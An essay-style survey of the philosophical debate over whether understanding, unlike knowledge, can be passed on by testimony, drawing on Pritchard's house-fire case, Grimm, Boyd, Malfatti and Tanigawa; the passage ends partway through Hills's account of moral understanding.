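# Can understanding be passed on by telling? Testimony, failed explanations and claims of special insight

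## Knowing because you were told, and understanding why

Testimony is one of the subjects of epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and related states of mind. Philosophers use the word for any occasion on which one person tells another something, not only for a witness speaking in court, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains. Testimony, then, is telling someone, in speech or writing, that something is so, where the hearer believes it on the speaker's word. Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or last night's football comes from testimony.

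Many philosophers think that understanding, unlike knowledge, can't be passed on simply by telling. A teacher can tell a class why tides rise and fall, and the pupils can believe every word, repeat it in an exam and still not understand. Philosophers have debated since about 1980 whether this gap between knowing and understanding is real, and how large it is. The question also matters outside philosophy, because people who have explained something at length and convinced nobody often conclude that their listeners didn't understand.

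### How telling passes on knowledge

Gretchen knows that the bakery is closed and tells a friend, who believes her and now knows it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives this example and the usual conditions for success: the speaker knows the thing, the hearer believes it because the speaker said so, and the hearer has no unanswered reason for doubt, such as seeing customers walk out with bread. Philosophers call this transmission, meaning that the hearer gains by testimony the same standing the speaker already has, in this case knowledge.

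Critics have attacked each part of this. Followers of David Hume hold that a hearer needs positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the speaker reliable. Followers of Thomas Reid think a hearer may believe what people say unless something counts against it. Hume's requirement makes it hard to see how a traveller could learn the way to her hotel from a stranger. Reid's view, however, seems to allow readers to believe anonymous bloggers. Jennifer Lackey has questioned whether the speaker must know at all. In her best-known case, a creationist teacher who does not believe that humans evolved from *Homo erectus* dutifully tells her class that they did, and the children seem to learn it from her. Another of Lackey's characters would believe his friend even with strong evidence that the friend was lying. When the friend tells him something true, he believes it but does not seem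 to know it. So the hearer's trust has to be reasonable, though it is unclear exactly what that requires.

Gaining knowledge by being told saves the hearer work. In *What is Transmission?*, John Greco (2015) describes a patient whose doctor reports that his test results are negative. The patient does not have to run the tests himself. But a customer who believes a used-car salesman's claim that a car has never been in an accident still has to check before he knows it, even if the salesman is telling the truth.

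Believing someone's word also differs from accepting their argument, and Allan Hazlett's *Understanding and Testimony* describes how to tell them apart. Suppose a historian tells you that General Grant was sober at the battle of Shiloh. If the historian turns out to be an impostor, you will drop the belief. If somebody asks for evidence, you may send them to the historian, and if the claim proves false, you may blame the historian. None of this holds when an argument has persuaded you, because you have judged the reasons yourself and are responsible for defending them. Readers of a long essay or book usually do both, taking many of the facts on the author's word and judging the reasoning for themselves.

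### Knowing about the tides and understanding them

A harbourmaster tells a girl that high water comes about twice a day, and she now knows that it does. She asks why, and he answers that the moon's gravity causes it. He is right and she believes him, so on the usual philosophical analysis she also knows why the tide rises and falls, because she knows that the moon causes it.

But the moon passes over the harbour only once a day. If the girl has no idea why there are two high tides, she does not yet understand why the sea behaves as it does. She would understand if she saw that the moon pulls hardest on the water nearest to it, less hard on the centre of the earth, and least on the water on the far side, so that the sea bulges on both sides and the turning earth carries the harbour through both bulges. Understanding why something is true means grasping the reasons or causes that make it true,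 as opposed to knowing that it is true or being able to name the cause. The harbourmaster may also understand the tides as a subject, including the part the sun plays, why high water comes about fifty minutes later each day, and why one bay has far bigger tides than the next. Philosophers call this objectual understanding.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports that Duncan Pritchard has used the tides to make the same point. He thinks someone who learns only that the moon causes the tides would keep asking questions until she saw how cause and effect are related.

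Hazlett disputes the argument that a person can know why without understanding why. He complains that it mixes two methods, using a theory to show that the person knows why and intuition to show that she doesn't understand. On his view, the girl could ordinarily say either that she doesn't really know why the tide rises, since she can't see how the moon could do it, or that she understands why (the moon) but doesn't get how it works. He is probably right that ordinary speech won't settle the matter. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, still lists whether understanding why is just a kind of knowledge among the most debated questions in the field. But whichever words we use, the girl who can only name the moon lacks something that the girl who sees the two bulges has.

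She lacks what is usually called grasp, a command of how a reason and its conclusion are connected. People show grasp by being able to explain, infer and handle similar cases. Alison Hills, who lists these abilities, calls it "cognitive control". Stephen Grimm compares it to having a map whose parts move. Someone who grasps how the tides work can imagine moving the moon closer, for example, and anticipate what happens to the rest of the system.

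It is easy to confuse understanding something with feeling that you understand it. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, has argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people commonly think they understand how a helicopter achieves lift, or how pedals propel a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. So neither the hearer's "aha" nor the speaker's sense of clarity is good evidence of understanding.

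### What pessimism claims

Pessimists about testimonial understanding hold that testimony cannot transmit understanding in the sense in which it can transmit knowledge. Optimists deny this. Hazlett stresses that pessimism is a comparative claim, which makes it harder to defend and to refute than it looks. Hearers must do some work before they understand, but this doesn't establish pessimism, because they must also do some work to gain knowledge. Pessimists have never denied that people come away from some lectures with understanding, so examples of such lectures don't refute them.

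Linda Zagzebski's *On Epistemology* (2008) contains one of the plainest statements of pessimism, but it also grants the point about lectures. Nobody can hand understanding to another person directly, she writes, but a good teacher can sometimes "recreate the conditions that produce understanding" and hope that the student will come to it too. Kenneth Boyd's *Testifying Understanding* (2017) quotes the passage and attacks the thesis he draws from it, that testimony is a direct source of knowledge but at best an indirect source of understanding. He illustrates the thesis with baseball. A newcomer asks why the pitcher has deliberately let the batter walk to first base. Her friend explains that this batter is very good and the next one poor, so the free base is the smaller risk. The newcomer gets several pieces of knowledge directly from her friend but, on the view Boyd attacks, must put them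 together herself.

Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, illustrates the difference with a corkscrew. If I hand you my corkscrew, you have a corkscrew. If I take it apart and hand you the pieces, it is doubtful that I have given you a corkscrew, and the more assembly you have to do, the more doubtful it gets. Pessimists think that a listener receives knowledge whole but has to assemble understanding from pieces. Some add that understanding is an achievement, others that it is an ability, and that one person cannot hand either to another. Both views rest on a simpler idea, which Grimm finds in the historian of philosophy Myles Burnyeat, that I can tell you a connection exists but cannot see it for you.

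Grimm himself became an optimist. Waiting at Paddington Station, he heard an announcement that a passenger's illness had delayed the train to King's Cross, and he and everyone else on the platform understood at once why there was no train. Knowledge, meanwhile, can be hard to pass on. A friend who hasn't studied phonetics will learn nothing new about phonemes from being told that they can take variant allophones. Grimm concludes that both knowledge and understanding pass easily to a hearer with the right background and with difficulty, if at all, to one without it.

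The Paddington case shows that a sentence or two can leave people understanding something they did not before. It is less clear how much of that understanding came from the announcement itself. The passengers already knew how a sick passenger might hold up a train, and Grimm agrees that the announcement presupposed this background and only added to it. The girl at the harbour has no such background about gravity, so "the moon" is little more to her than a name for the cause.

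*Education and the Transmission of Understanding* argues that testimony can transmit understanding, but that the best teaching has a higher aim, which is to produce students who can generate knowledge for themselves. Pessimism appeals to people, according to the essay, because they mistake this higher aim for a limit on what telling can do.

### Plato's jury

The idea is much older than the debate. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates tests the suggestion that knowledge is simply true belief against the example of the Athenian law courts, where a water-clock limited how long advocates could speak. He says that nobody could, in so short a time, teach the judges the truth about a robbery they had not witnessed, though a good speaker could persuade them of it. The judges might then reach the right verdict by hearsay, about something that one can know only by having seen it. Socrates concludes that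 they would have a true belief but not knowledge.

To a modern reader this seems harsh, since courts surely learn things from witnesses. Burnyeat and other scholars proposed that the Greek word *episteme*, usually translated as "knowledge", is closer to "understanding", and that Plato was right to think that hearsay could not supply understanding. Burnyeat also thought the passage contradicted itself, because it gives two reasons why the judges lack *episteme*: the water-clock's time limit, which more time would fix, and their not having been there, which no amount of time would fix. Tamer Nawar (2013), in *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*, replies that Socrates requires an eyewitness only for certain facts. On his reading, learners and eyewitnesses both get things right through an ability of their own, whereas the judges owe their belief to the advocate's skill.

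Nawar's reading makes the jury a better precedent for pessimism than the text alone does, because seeing a robbery is different from understanding why something is so. An eyewitness may not know why the thief did it, and many people understand natural selection even though nobody has witnessed it.

Philosophers later turned from understanding to the question of when a single claim counts as known, perhaps because of ancient scepticism or the religious wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Catherine Elgin, Jonathan Kvanvig and Zagzebski revived understanding as a topic late in the twentieth century. In *Recovering Understanding*, Zagzebski (2001) took from Plato and Aristotle the idea that understanding means grasping a structure, such as a car, a piece of music or a web of causes, in a form more like a picture or diagram than a sentence. If so, sentences would be a poor way to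 convey it. Hazlett replies that plain knowledge can also be hard to put into sentences. He knows what a house wren looks like but could not describe one well enough to distinguish it from similar birds.

### Whether a speaker who is wrong understands anything

Nobody can know something false, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone can understand something false. The question matters for testimony because a speaker cannot pass on what she does not have. Hills holds that "you cannot understand why p if p is false" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*). Zagzebski disagrees. Her example is the rule that a body falling in a vacuum gains 32 feet per second of speed every second. The rule is strictly false because it leaves out every source of gravity except the earth, but for most purposes it gives people a better understanding than the much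 more complicated truth would. Elgin adds the example of Copernicus, whose theory was an advance in understanding on the one it replaced, even though he wrongly thought that the earth goes round the sun in a circle.

A physicist can use the falling-body rule as a simplification without believing it to be exactly true, which somewhat weakens Zagzebski's example. Her view also has the awkward consequence that two people could each deny everything the other believes about a subject and still understand it equally well. And a student who gets a bad mark usually says that she thought she understood the material, not that she used to understand it.

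The disagreement is narrower than it appears. Zagzebski and Elgin are mainly concerned with understanding whole subjects, where a few false beliefs may do little harm. Most philosophers side with Hills about understanding why, and the definition above fits that view because it requires the reasons that make the thing true. Galileo thought the motion of the earth caused the tides by making the seas slosh about in their basins. He could explain this theory, draw consequences from it and apply it to particular seas, but he did not understand why the tide rises, because the theory was wrong. A person in Galileo's position has what Wayne Riggs calls "intelligibility", a sense of order and connection that need not match the facts.

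Such a speaker can then pass on only intelligibility. A hearer who finally "gets it" has a coherent but false picture, so a hearer who resists has missed no understanding. Nor can the speaker tell by introspection whether he understands or only seems to. Zagzebski once held that nobody can understand without understanding that they understand. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, replied with an example about a refrigerator. You open the door and find the light off and the inside warm. You notice that the cord is unplugged, and you take yourself to understand why the refrigerator has stopped. In fact it broke down from a short circuit, and somebody unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. Your mistake feels just like understanding. Grimm's reply looks decisive for claims about how the world works.

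### Meaning, belief, grasp and agreement

When one person explains something to another, they can pass on four things, sometimes one without the others. One is the meaning of the words. The friend who knows no phonetics may trust the speaker enough to believe that the sentence about allophones is true, but she can't believe the claim it expresses because she doesn't understand it. Even simple sentences need interpreting. A host who says "there isn't any food" does not mean that there is none on earth. Hearers need this linguistic understanding before they can gain even knowledge, and pessimism is not about it.

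Belief here means accepting a claim on the speaker's word. The girl at the harbour believes that the moon causes the tides but does not grasp how. A person can also grasp a theory without believing it. A historian of science may be able to explain Galileo's theory of the tides better than Galileo did, and work out that it predicts one high tide a day where most harbours have two, while thinking the theory plainly wrong.

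A speaker and hearer agree when they hold the same view on a question, even if they share none of their reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two detectives investigating the theft of a curry from a restaurant. One has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, and the other has excellent evidence that Seth did it alone. They agree that there was exactly one thief. Two people can also follow every step of each other's reasoning and still disagree, because one doubts a premise that the other accepts. So a speaker who hears "I still don't agree" cannot conclude from this that the hearer failed to grasp the argument. To find out, the speaker would have to ask her to explain it back, or to say what would follow if one of its premises were different.

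## A child told why the house burned down

Duncan Pritchard imagines that faulty wiring has burned down his house and that he understands how. When his young son asks why the house burned down, Pritchard tells him. The boy believes him but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why the house burned down, since he "surely does know" that the wiring caused it, but doesn't understand why. *Can Understanding Be Transmitted by Testimony?* (Tanigawa, 2025) quotes the passage as a clear illustration of pessimism, and most writers on the subject have discussed it.

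Nothing seems to have gone wrong in the conversation. The father understands the fire and tells the truth about it, and his son trusts him. If understanding could be passed on by telling, as knowledge can, the boy should now understand the fire too.

### The achievement argument

Pritchard thinks that understanding is an achievement, and he contrasts it with what a tourist gains by asking for directions. He borrows the example from Jennifer Lackey. The tourist, Jenny, arrives at a railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult she sees the way to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the area and tells her. Jenny now knows where the tower is, though she has done very little to earn it. Lackey thinks the case shows that people can know things without deserving any credit for it. Pritchard says, more cautiously, that most of the credit belongs to the passer-by.

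Jenny did use some ability, if only in choosing an adult to ask. Pritchard calls any success due to ability a weak achievement. It is a strong achievement if the person also overcomes a significant obstacle or exercises significant ability. As Carter and Gordon explain in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, he holds that understanding why something is so always involves a strong achievement, and that this gives it a special value which philosophers have often mistakenly credited to knowledge.

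Hazlett sets the argument for pessimism out in three lines:

1. Understanding is an intellectual achievement.
2. Nothing that a person gains by testimony is an intellectual achievement.
3. Therefore, nobody gains understanding by testimony.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Pessimism also involves a comparison between understanding and knowledge, so the argument needs a further premise, that knowledge need not be an achievement. Jenny's case seems to show this. But "achievement" must mean the same thing throughout, and most of the argument's problems come from that requirement.

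### Understanding that takes no effort

In Hazlett's example, you come home to find your pillow in tatters and your dog nibbling a scrap of it. You understand at once why the pillow is ruined, without making any effort or meeting any obstacle. If this is understanding, the first premise is false.

The pillow's owner understands because of what he sees, so the example doesn't yet show that someone can come to understand by being told. But suppose your flatmate rings you at work to say that your pillow is ruined. You ask why, and she says "the dog". You understand just as well as if you had come home and seen it yourself.

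Boyd thinks philosophers overlooked such cases because they mostly discuss things that are hard to understand. In *Testifying Understanding* he uses the example of a pitcher who deliberately lets a strong batter walk to first base. There is a runner on third and the fielding side needs one more out to end the inning, so a good hit now would let the runner score. A newcomer who has to ask what an out is will need to learn and connect several things before she sees why the pitcher did it. Someone who has watched baseball for years but never come across a deliberate walk will understand as soon as she is told that this batter is dangerous and the next one isn't. She already grasps how runs, outs and bases depend on one another, and only has to "slot in" the new fact.

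Boyd calls this easy understanding. A hearer gets it just by taking in what the speaker says, because she already has the background she needs. Some things are easy for nearly everyone. Anyone who can follow the instruction to move the paddle to hit the square understands how to play Pong, an early video game. Other things are easy only for people with training. An experienced boxer may need only to hear that fighting a left-hander is just like fighting a right-hander, except that you counter the left instead of the right. A beginner who hears the same advice may have to spar with a left-hander to understand it.

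On Boyd's account, a prepared hearer does the grasping herself as part of working out what the speaker means, and this takes no more effort than gaining a piece of knowledge would. Pritchard's example works the same way if we change the listener. When an adult neighbour asks the father about the fire and he gives her the same answer he gave his son, "faulty wiring", she understands why the house burned down.

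Pritchard's own remarks about golf make it hard to reply that whatever comes so easily can't really be understanding. He counts a long putt that Tiger Woods sinks with ease as a strong achievement, because it takes great ability. Boyd argues that experts are in the same position. A physics professor who understands a new result as soon as a colleague tells her about it is drawing on years of study. If understanding couldn't come easily, then the more physics she learned, the less new understanding she could gain, which is hard to believe. And if her understanding does count as a strong achievement, that casts doubt on the second premise too, because she gained it from a colleague's say-so.

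Another reply is that the easy cases involve too little understanding to matter. A diner who asks why a dish is so spicy and hears that the cook put jalapeños in it may know nothing about the chemistry that makes jalapeños hot. Grimm, who gives this example, answers that passing on a mild case of flu is still passing on the flu. He adds that when the passengers at Paddington heard that somebody had fallen ill, they could rule out a strike, faulty equipment or a terrorist attack, and he calls this "an important foothold of understanding".

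That standard looks too generous, because the boy, who can rule out lightning and arson, meets it. Yet he understands less than the diner, who knows that jalapeños make food hot. She grasps that connection as a cook would, though not as a chemist would, while the boy doesn't grasp at all how the cause he was told about led to the fire. Grimm is right that a little understanding is still understanding, but even a little takes more than ruling out other causes.

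### Knowledge that takes a lot

Hazlett rejects the second premise, although Jenny's case makes it look obvious. His reason is that a hearer has to do at least three things to gain knowledge by testimony, and each can be hard. First, she has to form the belief, which requires the right concepts. Federica Malfatti's example is the sentence "We cannot observe a superposition because of the phenomenon of decoherence". A physicist can say this to anybody, but few people are in a position to believe it. Second, the hearer has to work out what the speaker is telling her, despite accents, ambiguities, slips of the tongue and things left unsaid. Third, she has to judge whether the speaker is sincere and likely to be right.

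Philosophers disagree about how much this last task involves. Robert Audi compares a hearer's background beliefs to a trapdoor that normally stands open and shuts only when something seems wrong. Others, as the previous section explained, think the hearer needs positive reasons for trust before she believes anything. Even on Audi's view, the task can take considerable work. If three specialists tell a patient different things and he correctly works out which of them to believe, he has surely achieved something, and his knowledge still comes from testimony.

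In *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, Malfatti (2020) rejects the argument from effort and two others, one about trust and one about grasp. She suspects that the first persuades people because they compare easy knowledge with hard understanding, such as directions to a tower with the theory of quantum mechanics. But knowing the sentence about decoherence is harder than understanding the chewed pillow.

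This defeats the achievement argument if the question is how much work the hearer does, but that may be the wrong thing to compare. Suppose the passer-by in Chicago has a thick accent and a shifty manner, and Jenny has to try hard to make out his directions and decide whether to trust him. Once she has done so and believes him, she knows the way and has nothing left to do. The boy has also taken in what his father said and decided to believe it, but he still doesn't see how wiring can burn down a house.

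Gordon (2016), in *Social epistemology and the acquisition of understanding*, makes a similar point by setting two principles side by side. In slightly simplified form, they are:

- If a speaker knows something, and a hearer believes it because of what the speaker says and has no unanswered reason for doubt, then the hearer knows it too.
- If a speaker understands a subject, and a hearer believes what the speaker says about it and has no unanswered reason for doubt, then the hearer understands the subject too.

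Lackey had to invent a case to cast doubt on the first principle, that of the man who would trust his friend against any evidence, but a real case is enough to refute the second. As an undergraduate, Gordon went to lectures on anomalous monism, Donald Davidson's theory that every mental event is a physical event although no strict laws connect the two. She listened carefully, trusted the lecturer and believed his account of the theory, but she understood it only after going home and drawing several diagrams. Gordon says it is always an "open question" whether a hearer like this will understand.

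A few hard cases are enough to refute the second principle, because it covers every hearer and every subject. This holds even though Gordon is concerned with understanding whole subjects and Boyd could fairly complain that anomalous monism is another hard case. Grimm could make the better objection that the first principle guarantees that the hearer has the concepts she needs, because it requires her to believe what the speaker says, while the second doesn't guarantee that she has the background she needs for understanding. Grimm thinks the difference would disappear if both hearers had everything they needed in advance.

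It probably would, but the two hearers need different things. If a hearer believes a speaker who knows, and her trust is reasonable, she usually comes to know as well, but she may still not understand. Grimm himself says that the hearer's work differs in kind, since she gains knowledge by recovering what the speaker means and understanding by piecing connections together. So part of the contrast Pritchard noticed remains, though he was wrong to describe it in terms of achievement.

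### Whether the boy knows why

All of this assumes that the boy knows why the house burned down, and Hazlett doubts that this is clear. He had this case in mind when he complained about mixing theory with intuition. The boy, like the girl at the harbour, could just as well say that he doesn't really know why. Alison Hills claims that sentences of the form "you know why, but you don't understand why" sound perfectly natural to most people. Hazlett says it would be interesting to test this.

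Pessimists can lose this argument and still keep their position, because they are comparing understanding with knowledge that something is so. They can say that the boy knows that faulty wiring caused the fire, whether or not we call this knowing why.

Malfatti (2019) raises a more serious doubt in *On Understanding and Testimony*. In her version of the case, a fireman explains the fire to a five-year-old girl, and Malfatti suggests that the girl doesn't know what "faulty wiring" means. If so, it is hard to see how she could believe what the fireman told her, rather than just believe that he said something true. She would then be no better off than the friend who hears that phonemes take variant allophones. She would have gained neither understanding nor knowledge, so we could learn nothing from the case about the difference between them.

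We can repair the case by making the child older. A boy of ten may know that wires in the walls carry electricity to the lamps and that wires sometimes go wrong, but think that a faulty wire just makes the lamp stop working. He understands his father's sentence, believes it and knows that it is true, but has no idea how a faulty wire could burn down a house. Pritchard needs this case, and it depends on a carefully chosen listener. A child with too little background gains nothing from the father's words, and a child with plenty understands the fire at once. Only a child somewhere in between gains knowledge without understanding.

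### Telling, showing and explaining

Zagzebski's view that we grasp structures more in pictures than in sentences gives a different reason for pessimism, unrelated to effort. She argues that understanding means seeing how parts relate to one another, so what we understand is never "a discrete proposition". A proposition is anything that can be true or false, such as that the wiring was faulty. Hazlett turns this into an argument that we can't gain understanding by testimony, because everything we gain by testimony is propositional and understanding is not.

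The first step is plausible for large subjects but much less so for small ones. To understand why your pillow is ruined, you may need only the proposition that the dog chewed it up. Boyd treats the baseball case the same way. He thinks that what the fan understands is a set of propositions about the outs and the two batters, and the proposition that the pitcher let the batter walk because of them.

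Sometimes we need maps and diagrams to convey ordinary facts too, so using them to convey understanding doesn't show that understanding is something other than knowledge of facts. Hazlett's house wren was one example, and the location of Traverse City, Michigan, is another. To tell you exactly where the city is, he would have to point to a spot on his hand, because the lower part of the state is shaped like a mitten.

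He mainly objects to the second step. Zagzebski and Hills both picture testimony as one person asserting a single claim and another believing it, which Hazlett calls the "overly simple model". People also tell stories and show each other things, as when someone points to a picture in a book and says, "Millipedes look like this." Above all, they explain, using comparisons and answering questions. Hazlett borrows an example from Adam Green, in which a father is asked whether his daughter is an introvert. He says that she steals the show at dinner parties, but that the parties exhaust her and she sometimes slips away for a break. Asked whether she is an extrovert, then, he says that she is genuinely gregarious. He never gives a straight answer, but his listener understands the daughter better than if he had.

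Hazlett thinks that a pessimist who insisted that explaining is not testimony would settle the dispute by definition and make pessimism uninteresting. He proposes to look instead for the three marks that distinguish testimony from argument, which the historian's claim about General Grant had, and he thinks that understanding sometimes has all three. Suppose an electrician inspects the ruins and explains to the father how the fire began. If she turns out to be a fraud, he will give up the explanation. If the insurance company wants evidence, he will refer them to her, and if she was wrong, he can reasonably be angry with her.

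Some explanations, though, don't depend on trusting the speaker. Hazlett repeats a story about Alfred Hitchcock, who supposedly explained suspense by describing a bomb under a table. If the bomb goes off, the audience is surprised, and if it doesn't, they feel suspense. Once you see the point, it doesn't matter whether Hitchcock said this or knew anything about films. If someone doubted the explanation, you would tell them about the bomb rather than refer them to Hitchcock.

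The electrician's explanation falls between Hitchcock's bomb and the historian's claim about General Grant. The father has to take her word that a joint in the wiring was loose. He may also have to take her word that loose joints get hot, and if so, Hazlett is right that a hearer can rely on a speaker even for connections he now seems to see. But the father can see for himself that something very hot next to dry wood can start a fire. The more of the explanation he can judge for himself, the less Hazlett's marks apply to it. Hazlett has therefore shown that a hearer can gain some understanding while depending on the speaker. But he hasn't shown that the hearer depends on the speaker for the part he sees for himself, which is the part pessimists said nobody could pass on.

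### What counts as passing something on

Malfatti suggests that the two sides mean different things by "transmit". As Tanigawa reports her view, a strict conception of transmission requires the hearer to depend entirely on the speaker, who gets all the credit. A liberal conception requires only that testimony play a "robust and salient causal role" in what the hearer gains, and lets them share the credit. On the strict conception, understanding can't be transmitted, but neither can most knowledge, since hearers have to interpret and assess what they hear. On the liberal conception, there is no obvious reason why understanding can't be transmitted, just as knowledge can.

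Grimm reaches much the same conclusion. Adapting an image from Green, he compares pure transmission to sending a block of marble down a chute into somebody's wheelbarrow. He thinks neither knowledge nor understanding ever passes from speaker to hearer in this way, because the hearer always has some work to do. He likes Aristotle's remark, at the beginning of the *Posterior Analytics*, that all teaching by reasoning presupposes something the pupil already knows. He answers "It depends" when asked whether testimony can transmit understanding, because the hearer's background matters so much.

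The liberal conception may count too many cases as transmission. Gordon's lectures on anomalous monism played a robust and salient part in her coming to understand it, since without them she would have had nothing to diagram. But it seems odd to say that the lecturer transmitted his understanding to her while she was at home drawing diagrams. If he did, then Zagzebski's good teacher, who recreates the conditions that produce understanding and hopes for the best, also transmits it. Yet Zagzebski described that teacher to explain why nobody can transmit understanding.

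Hearers sometimes come to understand more than the speaker does. In *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, Malfatti (2019) describes Lilith, a science teacher who privately denies that human activity is warming the planet. When her principal asks her to give a seminar on climate change, she reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, masters the theory and teaches it conscientiously, answering all her pupils' questions. Malfatti argues that Lilith understands the theory but not the warming itself, because she doesn't accept the theory. Her pupils do, and they come to understand both. Tanigawa adds the example of a detective who works out what happened from the accounts of several witnesses, none of whom understands the case.

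These examples count against the picture of a chute. The witnesses had no understanding to pass on, so the detective's must have come from what they told him and his own ability to use it. Walters (2025), in *Transmitting Understanding*, also thinks the usual picture is too simple. Walters divides transmission into three stages and traces the conflicting intuitions about it to features of different stages. Walters concludes that, on this more detailed account, people can transmit understanding.

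### What is missing from the boy's point of view

In a talk in July 2025, Tanigawa granted the optimists that understanding can be easy and knowledge hard, and said he had no objection to using Malfatti's liberal conception of understanding and saying that testimony transmits it. He still thinks pessimism is true, because it is a comparative claim and the boy is worse off than his father in a way that has nothing to do with effort.

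He explains the difference using Jonathan Kvanvig's distinction between objective and subjective justification. A belief is objectively justified when it is reliably linked to the truth, and subjectively justified when the person holds it by his own standards of what is true or false. Suppose a reliable intuition about the weather tells you that it will rain tomorrow. Tanigawa says that you know it will rain, but you don't understand it, because nothing supports the belief from your own point of view.

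He argues that knowledge requires objective justification, which testimony can pass on, and that understanding requires subjective justification, which testimony can't pass on in the same way. The father has both. When he tells his son about the wiring, the boy's belief becomes reliably linked to the truth, because his father's is. But learning about the wiring doesn't make the fire any more intelligible to the boy, since he lacks his father's background knowledge and abilities. Effort plays no part in the argument, so cases where understanding is easy or knowledge is hard to get don't count against it.

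Tanigawa considers three objections. The first is that the boy does have a reason from his own point of view, which is that his father can be trusted. Tanigawa agrees, but says this isn't transmission because the boy hasn't received his father's grounds. The second is that the father could tell him those grounds. Tanigawa replies that whether they convinced the boy would still depend on his background and abilities, whereas objective justification passes to him directly as soon as the exchange succeeds. The third is that knowledge requires subjective as well as objective justification. Tanigawa thinks that only the more valuable kinds of knowledge require both.

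The reply to the first objection is weak, because Jenny doesn't receive the passer-by's grounds either. He knows the area first-hand, and she has only his word. If she can share his standing without sharing his grounds, it isn't clear why the boy can't.

Tanigawa could give a better answer. The boy already has a good enough reason to believe that the wiring caused the fire, but he has no idea how wiring could cause one. If ten firemen confirmed the cause, he would be more certain of it but just as baffled. "Subjective justification" is a good name for what he lacks only if it means seeing such a connection, and not just having a reason from one's own point of view. Subjective justification can't be all there is to understanding why, since Galileo's mistaken theory of the tides made excellent sense to him. But the argument only requires that nobody can understand why without it.

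Put this way, the repaired pessimism is modest. A hearer can ordinarily gain knowledge just by believing someone who knows, but to gain understanding from someone who understands, the hearer must also see the connection. Boyd and Grimm could accept this. They would add only that a well-prepared hearer sees the connection at once, and that it is then natural to say the speaker gave the hearer the understanding. Much of their remaining disagreement with Tanigawa is about the word "transmit".

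### What the boy already knows

So both sides agree that how much an explanation helps a hearer depends on what the hearer already knows. Malfatti explains how. On her account, you understand a fact by fitting it into the web of your other beliefs, and it can fail to fit in three ways. It may surprise you because you can't derive it from what you already believe. It may puzzle you because it contradicts something you believe. Or it may be connected to nothing else you believe, so you can't use it.

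The last of these happens to Isaac Newton in an example she takes from Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers. An angel appears to Newton in a dream and tells him that heavy bodies curve space-time and that gravity is an effect of this curvature, not a force. Newton, a religious man, believes the angel completely. But he doesn't know what space-time is and lacks the mathematics to find out, so even with the best possible source, he understands gravity no better than he did the day before.

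A contradiction between an explanation and what the listener already believes calls for a different remedy. Malfatti imagines a pupil whose history teacher tells her that Louis XVI was beheaded in 1793 because a regular trial had sentenced him to death. The pupil firmly believes that the king's power was absolute and that the law came from him. She accepts what the teacher says, but now she is also puzzled about how anyone could put such a king on trial. A classmate who knows that the revolutionaries had abolished the monarchy some months earlier isn't puzzled by this. To help the first pupil, someone has to find out what she believes about the king and get her to change it, because hearing more about the trial won't help.

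Gordon says a speaker can help a hearer understand by supplying true beliefs that she lacks and getting her to give up false ones. The speaker can also point out connections, correct mistaken ones, remove whatever is stopping her from seeing them and help her develop the abilities she needs. Some of this requires asking questions instead of making statements, as Gordon shows with the example of counselling. The speaker also has to choose which facts to supply. Gordon takes from Kvanvig a distinction between central beliefs, without which a person doesn't understand the subject at all, and peripheral ones, which only improve her understanding. The father could truthfully tell his son the age of the house, the name of the electrician and the exact time of the fire, and the boy still wouldn't understand why the house burned down.

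Suppose he asks the boy instead what happens when a wire goes wrong. The boy says the lamp stops working. The father now sees that the boy probably doesn't realize a faulty wire can get hot. He reminds him of the wires inside the toaster, which glow because electricity heats them. He explains that the wires in the wall normally stay fairly cool, but one joint was loose, and electricity passing through a loose joint makes heat build up there. The old, dry wood beside it caught fire. If the boy then asks about the wobbly socket at his grandmother's house, he has understood. If he had never seen a toaster, his father would have had to start with a different example.

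## A woman told that eating meat is wrong

Nobody thinks the boy did anything wrong by believing what his father said about the wiring. Many philosophers are less comfortable about Eleanor, a character Alison Hills introduced in 2009. Eleanor likes meat and has eaten it all her life, but she has recently realized that there may be moral objections to it. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend whose judgement she has good reason to trust. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her.

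If Eleanor had asked whether pigs can suffer, or how to fill in her tax return, nobody would have minded her deference, which means believing something because another person says so, without judging the reasons oneself. The puzzle is why deference seems odd when the question is moral. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) rejects two quick answers. The first is that there is no moral knowledge for the friend to pass on. If that were so, Eleanor should give up making moral judgements altogether, whereas most people think she should make up her own mind. The second is that nobody can tell who is a reliable judge of right and wrong, but that doubt applies just as much to Eleanor's own judgement.

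The example works only if eating meat is wrong, because nobody can understand why something is true if it is false. Philosophers who use the example usually assume this for the sake of argument, and readers who disagree can substitute another moral claim.

One might complain that Eleanor lacks something, even now that she believes the truth, or that she shouldn't have taken her friend's word. These complaints are easy to confuse, but several of the philosophers below accept the first and reject the second.

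### What Eleanor can and can't do

Hills thinks that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, by which she means understanding why a moral claim is true. To understand why p, on her account, you must believe that p and that q is the reason for it. In the right circumstances you must also be able to do six things:

1. follow an explanation of why p that someone else gives
2. explain why p in your own words
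3. conclude from q that p is true, or probably true
4. conclude from q′ that p′ is true, or probably true, where p′ and q′ are similar to p and q but not identical to them
5. give the right explanation, q, when you have the information that p
6. give the right explanation, q′, when you have the information that p′

Let p be the claim that eating meat is wrong, and let q be a reason that Hills offers as an illustration, that eating meat supports farming that causes too much suffering. For the similar case, let p′ be the claim that buying eggs from caged hens is wrong, and let q′ be the claim that buying them supports keeping hens in conditions that make them suffer too much.

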